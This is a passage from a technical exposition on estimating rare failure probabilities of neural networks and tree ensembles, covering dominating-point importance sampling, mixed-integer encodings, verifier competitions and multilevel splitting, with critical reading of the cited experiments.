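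The lower bound needs one assumption about the set: the nearest point a₁ must border the interior of S, meaning that there are small solid balls of dangerous inputs arbitrarily close to a₁. For any ε > 0, choose such a ball B on which the squared distance from the mean is at most D₁² + ε. Its probability is at least its volume times the lowest density on it, so

p ≥ vol(B) · (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp(−(D₁² + ε)/(2σ²)).

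We now take logarithms, multiply by −σ² and let σ go to zero. The terms from the volume and the powers of σ vanish, and since ε can be as small as we like, −σ² log p → ½D₁². By the bound on the second moment, the limit of −σ² log Ẽ[Z²] is at least D₁², twice the limit of −σ² log p. The ratio log Ẽ[Z²]/log p tends to 2, so the estimator is logarithmically efficient.

A forest satisfies the assumption about a₁ because S is a union of boxes and every box has positive volume. The nearest point of a box may lie on a face that belongs to the neighbouring box, since the tests in a tree have the form xᵢ ≤ a, but adding that face to S does not change p. A network can violate the assumption if a local maximum of its output equals γ exactly, because the peak is then an isolated dangerous point with probability zero. If it is also the nearest dangerous point, D₁ describes a place that contributes nothing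 to p, and the argument fails.

This limit is the older of the two. In 1990, Sadowsky and Bucklew gave a sufficient condition for shifted proposals to be efficient when the random quantity is an average of n terms and the set is fixed. If the terms are Gaussian with covariance Σ, the average has covariance Σ/n, so letting n grow is the same as letting σ² = 1/n shrink. *On Monte Carlo estimation of large deviations probabilities* (Sadowsky, 1996) unified several such special cases in an abstract setting that also covers whole random paths. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* states the result for mixtures over finitely many dominating points, assuming that S has no parts without interior. This is slightly stronger than the assumption used here, but forests also satisfy it.

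The forest experiments agree with the theory over the range of variances tested. Bai and colleagues trained a forest of three trees, with around 600 nodes each, on a function of two inputs and estimated p with 50,000 samples at each of several variances. The relative error rose from roughly 2.5 to 5 with the shifted proposal, and from 5 to 40 with a uniform proposal over a square containing the dangerous inputs. The number of runs needed for a 10% standard error therefore rose from about 600 to 2,500 with the shifted proposal and from 2,500 to 160,000 with the uniform one.

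### Gaussian mixtures and other inputs

Real inputs often fall into groups, such as highway and city driving, that a single Gaussian describes badly. Suppose X comes from N(μⱼ, Σⱼ) with probability πⱼ, for j = 1, …, m. Bai and colleagues find the dominating points separately for each group, since the most likely dangerous input depends on the starting point and on the shape of the spread. If group j has points aⱼ₁, …, aⱼᵣⱼ, the proposal is

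f̃ = Σⱼ Σᵢ (πⱼ/rⱼ) · N(aⱼᵢ, Σⱼ),

and the weight is again the full original density divided by the full proposal density. Corollary 4.4 gives the same guarantee as before, again on the condition that p is positive at every threshold.

The proof uses the fact that a ratio of two sums of positive terms never exceeds the largest ratio of matching terms. Here the matching terms are the original and shifted densities of a single group, whose ratio on S is at most rⱼ·exp(−½Dⱼ₁²). The overall weight is therefore at most the largest rⱼ times exp(−½D²), where D is the shortest distance from any group's mean to the set, measured in that group's own units. Bai and colleagues use this argument in their 2020 preprint, but the final version instead bounds the weight for each group by that group's own distance. That bound can fail for a group far from the set, because the weight there may reflect a nearer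 group, but the preprint's argument is sound and the corollary holds.

Using πⱼ as group j's share of the draws can waste samples. If a group that supplies 1% of the inputs accounts for nearly all the dangerous ones, only 1% of the draws go to that group's points, and the relative variance is up to a hundred times that of a proposal devoted to the group. Logarithmic efficiency allows such a constant factor, but different shares would remove most of the excess variance.

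Shifting the mean is a special case of exponential tilting, which multiplies the density by an exponential function and rescales it:

f̃(x) = f(x) · exp(sᵀx − λ(s)), where λ(s) = log E[exp(sᵀX)].

Tilting a Gaussian with s = Σ⁻¹(a−μ) gives exactly N(a, Σ). For other distributions, tilting also changes the shape. The general theory replaces ½D² with the rate function I(y), the largest value of sᵀy − λ(s) over all s, and defines the half-space beyond a by s_aᵀ(x−a) ≥ 0, where s_a is the tilt that moves the mean to a. Arief and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for these distributions under further conditions. One condition is that a dangerous input stays dangerous when any of its coordinates increases, which is plausible for some safety measures but not for a typical image classifier. Heavy-tailed distributions, where λ(s) is infinite for every nonzero s, cannot be tilted.

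Tilting is sufficient for efficiency where these results apply, but not necessary. *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for logarithmic efficiency and constructs two efficient estimators that are not tilts. Choi and Glynn analyse how many runs a non-optimal proposal needs and use this to derive diagnostics for importance sampling.

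## Finding those inputs in neural networks and random forests by optimisation

The mixture proposal needs a complete list of dominating points, and a trained predictor does not come with one. Huang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues build the list one point at a time. Their search has four steps:

1. Start with an empty list A.
2. Find the most likely dangerous input that no point in A covers yet. This means minimising (x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ) subject to g(x) ≥ γ and (aᵢ−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−aᵢ) < 0 for every aᵢ in A.
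3. Add the solution to A and return to step 2.
4. Stop when no input satisfies the constraints.

Each point adds one linear constraint, called a cut, which removes the half-space beyond that point from the search. Once no rare-event points remain in the search, the removed half-spaces cover the whole rare-event set, as the efficiency theorem requires. According to *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, the same loop works for tilted non-Gaussian distributions if the rate function I(x) replaces the squared distance.

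For a piecewise linear predictor, the search must end. When step 2 returns a point a on some linear piece, the dangerous inputs on that piece that satisfy all the earlier cuts form a convex set, so they all lie in the half-space beyond a. Each round therefore removes all the remaining dangerous inputs from at least one piece. The list contains no redundant points, because a satisfies the earlier cuts and so lies outside every earlier half-space, and it is too close to the mean to lie in any later one.

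In the two-ReLU example, with g(x) = |x₁| and γ = 4, the first round minimises x₁² + x₂² subject to |x₁| ≥ 4. The points (4, 0) and (−4, 0) both minimise this, and the solver returns one of them, say (4, 0). Its cut is 4(x₁ − 4) < 0, or x₁ < 4. The second round returns (−4, 0), whose cut is x₁ > −4. In the third round, the cuts require −4 < x₁ < 4, which contradicts |x₁| ≥ 4, so the search stops with both points.

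Since the search finds points in order of increasing distance from the mean, an analyst can stop early and still bound the error. For standard Gaussian inputs, if the last point is at distance D, every uncovered dangerous input is at least that far away, so their total probability is at most P(‖X‖ ≥ D). This bound is weak in high dimensions. In ten dimensions, a half-space at distance 4 has probability 3.2×10⁻⁵, but P(‖X‖ ≥ 4) is 0.10. The search would have to reach a distance of about 7 before the bound fell below 1% of the half-space's probability.

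### Why the cuts need a margin

Numerical solvers cannot enforce a strict inequality, so they treat "<" as "≤". Each dominating point lies exactly on its own cut and therefore still satisfies the relaxed constraint. If the next dominating point is further out, the solver returns the old one again, and the search never ends.

Huang and colleagues had a related problem because their solver found each point only approximately, with an error of up to 0.02 in the squared distance. A cut through the approximate point might not remove the true one, so they replaced the zero on the right-hand side of the cut with −δ and set δ = 0.1.

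This margin also removes a thin strip of inputs just short of the hyperplane, some of which may be dangerous. In the strip, the exponential factor in the likelihood ratio is at most e^δ, so the bound on the weight rises from r·exp(−½Dᵢ²) to r·exp(−½Dᵢ² + δ), an increase of only 10.5% for δ = 0.1. If one search at unit variance is also used for smaller noise levels σ², the factor becomes e^(δ/σ²), which is 28 at σ² = 0.03 with the same δ. The margin should then shrink in proportion to σ².

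### Writing a network as a mixed-integer program

The objective in step 2 is a convex quadratic function and the cuts are linear, but the constraint g(x) ≥ γ makes the problem difficult because it usually describes a non-convex set. For a ReLU network, adding a variable for the output of every unit and a binary variable for every ReLU turns the problem into a mixed-integer program with linear constraints.

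Take one unit with input v and output y = max(v, 0), and suppose that v always lies between l and u, where l is negative and u positive. The encoding is

y ≥ v,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ v − l(1 − z),  y ≤ uz,  z ∈ {0, 1}.

If z = 1, the first and third constraints give y = v, and the second then requires v ≥ 0. If z = 0, the second and fourth give y = 0, and the first requires v ≤ 0. So z indicates whether the unit is on. If the bounds show that v never changes sign, the unit needs no binary variable, because y is either always equal to v or always zero.

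The encoding comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which uses it to compute the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. If the noise has the same variance in every direction and the change is measured by Euclidean distance, this computation is the first round of the dominating-point search, and later rounds add only the linear cuts.

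For the two-ReLU network, let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the units with inputs x₁ and −x₁. The threshold constraint is y₁ + y₂ ≥ 4, and there are four combinations of z₁ and z₂. If both are 0, the output is 0. If both are 1, x₁ must be 0, so the output is 0 too. Neither case satisfies the constraint. The other two combinations give the half-planes x₁ ≥ 4 and x₁ ≤ −4.

Larger networks have too many combinations to list, so a solver uses branch and bound. It first lets every z take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an easy convex problem whose minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. It then fixes some of the variables at 0 or 1, solves the convex problem again, and drops any branch whose lower bound exceeds the value of the best solution found so far.

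Loose values of l and u can make these lower bounds nearly useless. Suppose the analyst restricts x₁ to between −B and B, so that l = −B and u = B for both units, and the solver fixes z₁ = 1. Then y₁ = x₁ ≥ 0, but z₂ can still take any value between 0 and 1, so y₂ can be as large as (B − x₁)/2. The threshold constraint then requires only x₁ ≥ 8 − B. With B = 10 the lower bound on the squared distance is 0, with B = 5 it is 9, and with B = 4 it is 16, the true value. A solver that recomputes the bounds after fixing z₁ gets u = 0 for the second unit and a lower bound of 16 for any B. Recomputing the bounds takes more work in a deep network, because errors in the bounds of one layer widen the bounds of the next.

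Gaussian inputs have no natural limits, so the analyst must choose a box for x before calculating any bounds, and a box that is too small may exclude a dominating point. If the analyst already has an uncovered dangerous input at distance R from the mean, the next dominating point is no further away than R, so a box containing every point within R of the mean is safe.

### Other layers and the wrong-class condition

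A convolutional layer computes weighted sums over small patches of its input and adds constants, so linear equations can describe it without binary variables. The same is true of average pooling and of normalisation with fixed parameters.

Max pooling replaces a group of numbers v₁, …, v_m with the largest. If all of them lie between l and u, the encoding is

y ≥ vᵢ for every i,  y ≤ vᵢ + (u − l)(1 − zᵢ) for every i,  Σ zᵢ = 1,  zᵢ ∈ {0, 1}.

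Exactly one zᵢ equals 1, and y may not exceed the corresponding entry vᵢ. The first group of constraints requires y to be at least as large as every entry, so that entry must be the maximum. Bai and colleagues print a minus sign before (u − l), but they must have intended a plus sign, because a minus sign would require y to be both at least vᵢ and strictly below it whenever zᵢ = 0.

For a classifier, the dangerous event is that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right class c. With scores g₁, …, g_K that lie between l and u, Bai and colleagues write this as

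g_c ≤ gⱼ + (u − l)(1 − zⱼ) for every j ≠ c,  Σ zⱼ ≥ 1,  zⱼ ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting zⱼ = 1 imposes g_c ≤ gⱼ, and the sum constraint requires zⱼ = 1 for at least one wrong class j. As before, the scores are the inputs to the softmax.

### Writing a forest as a mixed-integer program

The encoding of a random forest has variables for the tests and for the leaves. Let aᵢⱼ be the j-th smallest value against which any tree compares the coordinate xᵢ. The split variable zᵢⱼ is 1 if xᵢ ≤ aᵢⱼ and 0 otherwise. If the box for x runs from −B to B in every coordinate, these constraints link z to x:

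xᵢ ≤ aᵢⱼ + 2B(1 − zᵢⱼ),  xᵢ > aᵢⱼ − 2Bzᵢⱼ,  zᵢⱼ ≤ zᵢ,ⱼ₊₁,  zᵢⱼ ∈ {0, 1}.

The third constraint expresses that an input below one split value is also below every larger one.

The leaf variable y_{t,k} is 1 if tree t sends the input to its leaf k. For a test s in tree t, let left(s) be the leaves that an input can still reach if it passes the test, let right(s) be those it can reach if it fails, and write z(s) for the split variable of the test. The constraints are

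Σ y_{t,k} over k in left(s) ≤ z(s),

Σ y_{t,k} over k in right(s) ≤ 1 − z(s),

Σ y_{t,k} over all leaves k of tree t = 1,  y_{t,k} ≥ 0.

An input that fails the test has z(s) = 0, which rules out every leaf on the left branch. After all the tests, only one leaf remains in each tree, and its variable must be 1 because the tree's leaf variables sum to 1. The leaf variables therefore don't need to be restricted to integers. If λₜ is the weight of tree t and p_{t,k} is the value in its leaf k, the threshold constraint is Σₜ Σₖ λₜ p_{t,k} y_{t,k} ≥ γ.

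The 2020 preprint by Bai and colleagues has right(s) in both branch constraints, which is an error that does not appear in the accepted manuscript. Since z(s) and 1 − z(s) cannot both be 1, the preprint's version would rule out every right-hand leaf and leave each tree with only one possible output.

For example, a single tree might first test whether x₁ ≤ 2. Inputs that pass get the output 0. The others are tested for x₂ ≤ 3 and get 1 if they pass and 5 if they fail. With γ = 4, only the leaf with value 5 is high enough, so both split variables must be 0, and the dangerous set is x₁ > 2 and x₂ > 3. For standard Gaussian inputs, the nearest point is the corner (2, 3), which is itself safe because it passes the first test. A solver has to step slightly past the corner, but this makes no practical difference to a Gaussian proposal centred there.

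### Bisection and Benders decomposition for larger forests

Huang and colleagues handle larger forests by turning the problem around. Instead of minimising the distance subject to a high output, they maximise the output within a given distance:

h(η) = max g(x) subject to ‖x‖² ≤ η.

The function h never decreases, and the smallest η with h(η) ≥ γ is the squared distance to the nearest dangerous input. Bisection finds this η by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. If h at the midpoint is at least γ, the answer is in the lower half; otherwise it is in the upper half. Starting from an interval of length M, reaching a precision of ε takes about log₂(M/ε) evaluations of h, or 13 for M = 50 and ε = 0.01.

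Each evaluation is still a large optimisation problem, but its trees are nearly independent because only the split variables connect the leaf variables of different trees. Benders decomposition, which Mišić had already applied to tree ensembles, uses this structure. The main problem keeps x and the split variables z, and represents tree t's output by a single variable θₜ. At first θₜ has only a few upper limits, so the main problem may overestimate what a tree can output. After each solution, the algorithm compares every θₜ with tree t's output for the chosen z. Wherever θₜ is too high, it adds a linear inequality to correct it, then solves the main problem again. When no θₜ is too high, the solution is optimal.

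The inequalities come from the dual of a small linear program for each tree, and they are valid for every z. In the example tree, z₁ is 1 when x₁ ≤ 2, and z₂ is 1 when x₂ ≤ 3. Two of the inequalities are θ ≤ 5(1 − z₁), which limits the output to 0 when x₁ ≤ 2, and θ ≤ 1 + 4(1 − z₂), which limits it to 1 when x₂ ≤ 3. A large forest has very many valid inequalities, but the algorithm generates only those that the current solution violates. The cuts for earlier dominating points involve only x, so they go into the main problem and leave the tree calculations unchanged.

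### How far exact solvers reach

The number of variables and constraints grows in proportion to the number of neurons or tree nodes, but solving time may grow much faster. Mixed-integer quadratic optimisation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case, although specialised solvers do well on many instances. A good guess can find a dominating point quickly, but it cannot prove that no uncovered dangerous input exists. The solver has to prove this in the final round, which makes that round demanding.

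Exact neural network verifiers answer the same kind of question, whether any input in a given region violates a given property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual competition that tests these verifiers on common hardware, and describes that year's winner, α,β-CROWN. The tool uses a graphics processor to calculate linear bounds on every layer and combines them with branch and bound. It uses a mixed-integer program only for smaller networks, with tight bounds from the first method as l and u. Its developers had added a technique that more than halved problem size and running time on one class of problems from control theory.

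The same tool won again in 2026. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108. The networks had between a few hundred and 138 million parameters.

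These figures overstate the size of network that the dominating-point search could handle. Many of the problems concern tiny regions, such as all images within 1/255 of a given image in every pixel, or a camera shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. In a region that small, most ReLU units never switch, so few binary variables remain undecided. But a search over Gaussian inputs has to cover everything out to several standard deviations. The competition problems closest to such a search are a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons, and a set of safety certificates for controllers, which the verifier has to check over the entire input range. The certificate networks have two to six inputs and only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

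Even with small regions, some queries remain too hard to answer. In tests for one benchmark, α,β-CROWN failed to answer 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers within the limit of 1,000 seconds per query. For the worst of the six networks, it failed on 14%. A dominating-point search makes a long series of such queries about a single record, and it needs an answer to every one to complete its list.

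Combining the search with a modern verifier looks feasible. Bisection on the distance would turn the minimisation into yes-or-no questions. The cuts are linear constraints on several inputs at once, which the competition's file format could not express directly until the version introduced in 2026.

Incorrect results are a more serious problem than slow run times. Ladner and colleagues count at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, which had one. Rounding is part of the difficulty. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so a property could be proved for the exact problem and refuted for the relaxed one. The 2026 rules require counterexamples to satisfy the input constraints exactly and put those that miss an output constraint by up to 10⁻⁴ in a separate category.

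If the solver returns a point whose output is slightly below γ, the importance sampling proposal is still good, and the estimate stays unbiased because the sampling step runs the predictor itself on every draw. It is more serious if the solver wrongly reports that no points remain to be found, because the search then ends early and the mixture lacks a component.

### Experiments with two inputs

Huang and colleagues first tested the method on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each. They trained it to reproduce

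(x₁ − 5)³ + (x₂ − 4.5)³ + (x₁ − 1)² + x₂² + 500

at 2,601 grid points on the square from 0 to 5, with γ = 500 and standard Gaussian inputs. The search returned one dominating point, (3.37, 2.61), at distance 4.26 from the mean. The rival method drew inputs uniformly from the square and weighted them accordingly. The shifted Gaussian needed about 12,000 samples to match the precision that the uniform proposal reached with 50,000.

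The method gained a factor of four over the uniform proposal, which already performs well in two dimensions. The dangerous set is roughly convex and lies at distance 4.26, so p is at most about 10⁻⁵ and the relative error of crude Monte Carlo exceeds 300. In later experiments by Bai and colleagues with the same function, the uniform proposal had a relative error between 5 and 55. Its error would be far larger with many inputs, because the dangerous set fills a smaller share of the box as inputs are added. The comparison therefore shows that the method works, but gives little indication of how large the gain would be on a larger problem.

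Bai and colleagues tested inputs with different variances at γ = 500. As the variance shrank, the relative error for the network rose from 2.5 to 10 with their shifted Gaussian estimator and from 5 to 55 with the uniform proposal. The number of runs needed for a 10% standard error therefore rose from about 600 to 10,000 with the shifted Gaussian and from about 2,500 to 300,000 with the uniform proposal.

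For the three-tree forest from the previous section, the nearest dangerous input is (3.05, 2.65), at distance 4.04, compared with 4.26 for the network. On the exponential scale, this makes the forest's p about 2.5 times the network's at unit variance and about 20 times at a variance of 0.3. Although both predictors approximate the same function, their values of p can differ by much more than the sampling error of either estimate.

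A second function, with two peaks, was meant to test whether the search could find several points. With γ = 8, the search found (0.11, 4.16) and (4.19, 3.59) for a network with 100 and 50 hidden units. Huang and colleagues report that the uniform proposal needed roughly four times as many samples as the mixture for this network, and three times as many for a forest of two trees. But the two points are 4.16 and 5.51 from the origin, so the region around the second is about 700 times less likely, counting only the exponential term. An estimator that missed that region would have given nearly the same estimate. Two regions of similar probability, as in the two-ReLU network, would have made a harder test.

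In networks with 100 units in the first hidden layer and 50 to 100 in the second, Bai and colleagues found the first dominating point in only 0.205 to 0.436 seconds, with no visible trend as the second layer grew. This is weak evidence about scaling because the range of 150 to 200 neurons is narrow and the times exclude all later rounds, including the final proof that no dominating points remain to be found. The problem also has only two inputs, so the first layer's 100 units divide the input space into at most 5,051 regions. With more inputs, the number can be far larger.

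### The telescope data

The most realistic experiment uses the MAGIC Gamma Telescope data set, which is public and has 19,020 records. Each record describes the image of a particle shower in the atmosphere by ten numbers, and the task is to tell whether gamma rays or cosmic rays caused the shower. Bai and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten trees and a neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units on 15,000 of the records. On the remaining records, the ensemble was 85.6% accurate and the network 87%. The appendix describes the ensemble as boosted, meaning that each new tree is trained to correct the earlier trees' mistakes. The trees in a usual random forest are trained independently, but the encoding is the same for both kinds of ensemble.

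They then took one test record that both models classified correctly, added Gaussian noise, and estimated the probability that the noise changes a model's classification. The search found 53 dominating points for the random forest and 217 for the neural network. Rescaling the noise does not move these points, so one search per model covered all variances from 0.03 to 0.1. With 50,000 samples per estimate, all the 95% confidence intervals were narrow.

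The result shows that a complete search is possible with ten inputs and that a mixture with hundreds of components can still give a small variance, but it does not establish that the estimates are right. In the experiments with two inputs, the uniform proposal gave a second estimate of the same probability, and the two agreed. The experiment on the telescope data used no second method, and its confidence intervals come from the same samples as the estimates. Crude Monte Carlo at the largest variance could have served as a check if the probability there is not too small.

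Bai and colleagues give no running time for this search. Finding 217 points takes at least 218 rounds, including a last round that finds nothing. At 0.3 seconds per round, as in the small example, the search would take about a minute for this record and two and a half days for the roughly 3,500 test records that the network classifies correctly. The real times may be much longer, because this problem has ten inputs instead of two and every round adds a constraint. The network has only 40 hidden units, and the count of 217 comes from a single record, so it may not be typical even for a network of that size. Arief and colleagues apply the same search to a classifier trained on the outcomes of a black-box system. They need only one list of points for the whole problem, so they run the search only once.

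## Reaching the high-risk set through a sequence of intermediate levels

Multilevel splitting only requires running the predictor, whereas the exact search for dominating points needs the predictor's weights and suits only small networks. Splitting approaches the rare-event set in stages, concentrating first on the tenth of inputs with the highest outputs, then on the top tenth of those, and so on until the output reaches γ. Kahn and Harris introduced the idea around 1950 to study particle transmission. Structural engineers use a version called subset simulation.

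The stages need a score function s(x), a number that rises as an input approaches the rare-event set. For the event g(X) ≥ γ, the predictor's output can serve as the score. Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = γ. An input above one level is also above every lower one, so

p = P(s(X) ≥ L₁) · P(s(X) ≥ L₂ | s(X) ≥ L₁) · … · P(s(X) ≥ L_K | s(X) ≥ L_{K−1}).

Each factor can be as large as 0.1 even when p is 10⁻¹², and a modest sample is enough to estimate a probability of 0.1.

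For a classifier, the score is the margin g̃ from the robustness problem, which is the best wrong class's score minus the right one's. It is far below zero when the classifier is confident and rises towards zero as a wrong class's score approaches the right one's, so the last level is 0. Only the order of the margins matters, but they have to differ, which is a practical reason to compute them from the scores that enter the softmax. After the softmax, a very confident classifier gives the right class 1 and every other class almost 0, and in single-precision arithmetic the margin rounds to exactly −1 for many inputs.

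### One run, step by step

The adaptive version chooses its levels as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs from the distribution of X and compute their scores.
2. Sort the scores and set the next level at the value that a fraction ρ of the samples reach, often ρ = 0.1. If that value is above γ, use γ.
3. Record the fraction of samples at or above the level.
4. If the level is γ, stop and multiply all the recorded fractions. The product is the estimate of p.
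5. Otherwise discard the samples below the level and draw N copies at random from the survivors.
6. Move every copy by M Markov chain steps that stay above the level, and return to step 2.

Step 6 is necessary because the copies start as duplicates. The usual tool is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a random nearby point x′ for a copy at x. If s(x′) is below the level, the copy stays at x. Otherwise it moves to x′ with probability min(1, f(x′)/f(x)), where f is the density of X. This formula assumes that the proposal is as likely to lead from x′ to x as from x to x′. These steps preserve the distribution of X above the level, and after enough of them the copy's position no longer depends on where it started. Long steps mostly land below the level and short ones barely move the copy, so Webb and colleagues adjust the step length to keep the acceptance rate near 23%.

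They also make the algorithm stop and return zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. This is needed because, if no input violates the property, p is zero and the levels keep rising without ever reaching the last one.

In the two-ReLU example with γ = 4 and score |x₁|, a large population gives levels near 1.64, 2.58, 3.29 and 3.89, which |x₁| exceeds with probabilities 10⁻¹, 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. About 63% of the last population reaches 4, so the estimate is about 0.1⁴ × 0.633 = 6.33×10⁻⁵, which matches the correct value of p.

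### What a run costs

Suppose the moves work perfectly, so that every population consists of N independent draws from the right conditional distribution. A recorded fraction then has relative variance (1−ρ)/(ρN), the crude Monte Carlo formula with ρ in place of p. For independent factors, small relative variances nearly add up, and K levels give

relative variance ≈ K(1−ρ)/(ρN).

For p = 10⁻¹² and ρ = 0.1, there are 12 levels, and the relative variance is 108/N. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires N = 10,800 samples per level.

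The Markov steps account for most of the computation, because each proposal requires a run of the predictor. There are 11 rounds of moves between the 12 populations, so the total is N(1 + 11M) runs. That is 11.9 million runs for M = 100 and 119 million for M = 1,000, whereas crude Monte Carlo would need 10¹⁴.

The advantage can disappear for less extreme events. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 10% standard error in the two-ReLU example, assuming 100 steps are enough for perfect mixing.

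| Threshold γ | Crude Monte Carlo | Splitting, ρ = 0.1, M = 100 | Mixture over both dominating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37,000 | 420,000 | 340 |
| 4 | 1.58 million | 1.47 million | 450 |
| 5 | 174 million | 3.3 million | 570 |
| 6 | 50.7 billion | 6.1 million | 690 |

The choice of ρ matters less. At a fixed accuracy, the total computation is roughly proportional to K²(1−ρ)/ρ, where K = log p/log ρ, and is smallest near ρ = 0.2. It is about 10% higher at ρ = 0.1 and about 35% higher at ρ = 0.5.

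Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimator is unbiased however many of the lowest samples each step replaces, as long as that number is fixed and the replacements are exact draws from the conditional distribution. But *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) acknowledges that exact draws are rarely possible in real applications.

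With Markov chain moves, the formula above becomes a lower bound. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) gives the limiting variance for large N as the perfect-case value plus a term for each level, though the printed formula counts one level too few in the perfect-case part. Each extra term measures how much a sample's chance of eventually reaching the rare-event set depends on its position after the move, and is zero if the new position is independent of the old one. The paper also proves that choosing the levels from the samples gives the same limiting variance as fixing those levels in advance. The proof assumes that the score has a continuous, positive density at every level, which a ReLU network may satisfy but a random forest cannot.

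### Splitting on neural networks

Webb and colleagues brought the method to neural networks in 2018. Their first test used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network has a layer of 40 linear units, max pooling, 19 ReLU units and two outputs, and is small enough for exact verifiers. Of the 500 safety properties, 172 have violations. With ρ = 0.1, N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, splitting found violations of all 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Crude Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples missed eight of the 172. Where crude Monte Carlo produced enough hits for a comparison, the two methods' estimates agreed closely.

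A splitting run took about 3 seconds, and a crude Monte Carlo run with 10¹⁰ samples took 3 minutes. This comparison overstates splitting's speed advantage for the more common violations, because crude Monte Carlo needs far fewer samples to estimate how often they occur.

The settings were tested on the same network. For properties with a probability above about 3×10⁻⁷, raising ρ to 0.25 or 0.5 introduced a bias, which longer chains reduced. Increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference. This suggests that the remaining error came from imperfect mixing, which a larger population does not correct.

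They then tested image classifiers, adding uniform noise of up to ε to every pixel. The networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units. On MNIST, 250 steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network had about four times as many inputs and needed longer chains, up to 2,000 steps. The largest model was a DenseNet with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100. Memory limited its population to 300 samples. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while crude Monte Carlo with five million samples took about an hour.

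Splitting matched crude sampling wherever crude sampling was feasible, but that range is limited. The five billion samples used for MNIST and CIFAR-10 yield a hundred hits at a probability of 2×10⁻⁸, and the smaller sample used for the DenseNet yields that many at 2×10⁻⁵. Smaller estimates had no independent check, and Webb and colleagues set the minimum probability at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, in an experiment on networks during robustness training. Training against perturbations of up to 0.1 also made the network more robust to noise of size 0.2, but its robustness to noise of size 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data, which a yes-or-no certificate at size 0.1 would not have revealed.

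### Replacing one sample at a time

The last-particle method is a variant that replaces only the lowest-scoring sample at each iteration. That sample's score becomes the new level, and its replacement is a copy of another sample, moved by t Markov steps. With exact conditional draws and a continuous score, the number of replacements R before every sample is in the rare-event set follows a Poisson distribution with mean −N log p. The estimate of p is (1 − 1/N)^R, and its relative variance is p^(−1/N) − 1, results that *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) restates from earlier work.

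Estimating p = 10⁻¹² with a 10% standard error takes about 2,780 samples and 76,700 replacements. With 100 steps per replacement, that is 7.7 million runs of the predictor, about a third fewer than the 11.9 million for ordinary splitting. But the replacements have to happen one after another, so the method is poorly suited to graphics processors.

Tit, Furon and Rousset use the method to test whether p is below a critical probability p_c in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021). They certify the network if the lowest score is still below zero after m iterations, and choose m so that a network with p ≥ p_c passes with probability at most α. The required m grows in proportion to log(1/p_c). With two samples, p_c = 10⁻³⁰ and α = 0.01, m is only 167.

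For Gaussian noise they propose the move

x′ = (x + hZ)/√(1 + h²),

where Z is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and h sets the step length. If x is standard Gaussian then so is x′, so the algorithm only has to check the level. For other noise distributions, they run the chain on a Gaussian vector and transform it into the noise.

Tit and colleagues say their method takes four orders of magnitude less computation than that of Webb and colleagues, but they compare two samples and 50 steps with 1,000 samples and 1,000 steps. Two samples can support a test, but they usually give a poor estimate of the probability. With N = 2 and p = 10⁻¹², a typical run makes 55 replacements and returns 2⁻⁵⁵, which is about 36,000 times too low. Occasional huge overestimates keep the average correct. The test is also imprecise with two samples. With p_c = 10⁻³⁰, a network whose true violation probability is 10⁻³⁶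 passes only about half the time. With 20 samples, a network passes about half the time when its true violation probability is 10⁻³².

Tit and colleagues compared the test with an exact verifier on 225 cases from the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using p_c = 10⁻⁵⁰. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier had certified, but also nine that the verifier had rejected. They attribute these nine errors to a value of p_c that was still too high. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in five dimensions a roughly cubic region with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ under uniform inputs spans about 10⁻¹⁰ of the range in each direction, which is finer than single-precision arithmetic can resolve. It seems at least as likely that the two samples moved towards the wrong part of the input space. The test made the same decisions in ten repeated runs, so repeating it would not have exposed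 the errors.

The method needs few enough runs to be practical for large image classifiers. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, it averaged about 1,000 to 1,500 runs per image with p_c = 10⁻¹⁵. At noise of size 0.02, it passed 71 of 100 images for a MobileNet and 81 for a ResNet50.

### Slow mixing and gradient-informed moves

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a random step in that many dimensions rarely points towards a misclassification. Short steps leave the copies close to their starting points, so a few early survivors determine the later samples.

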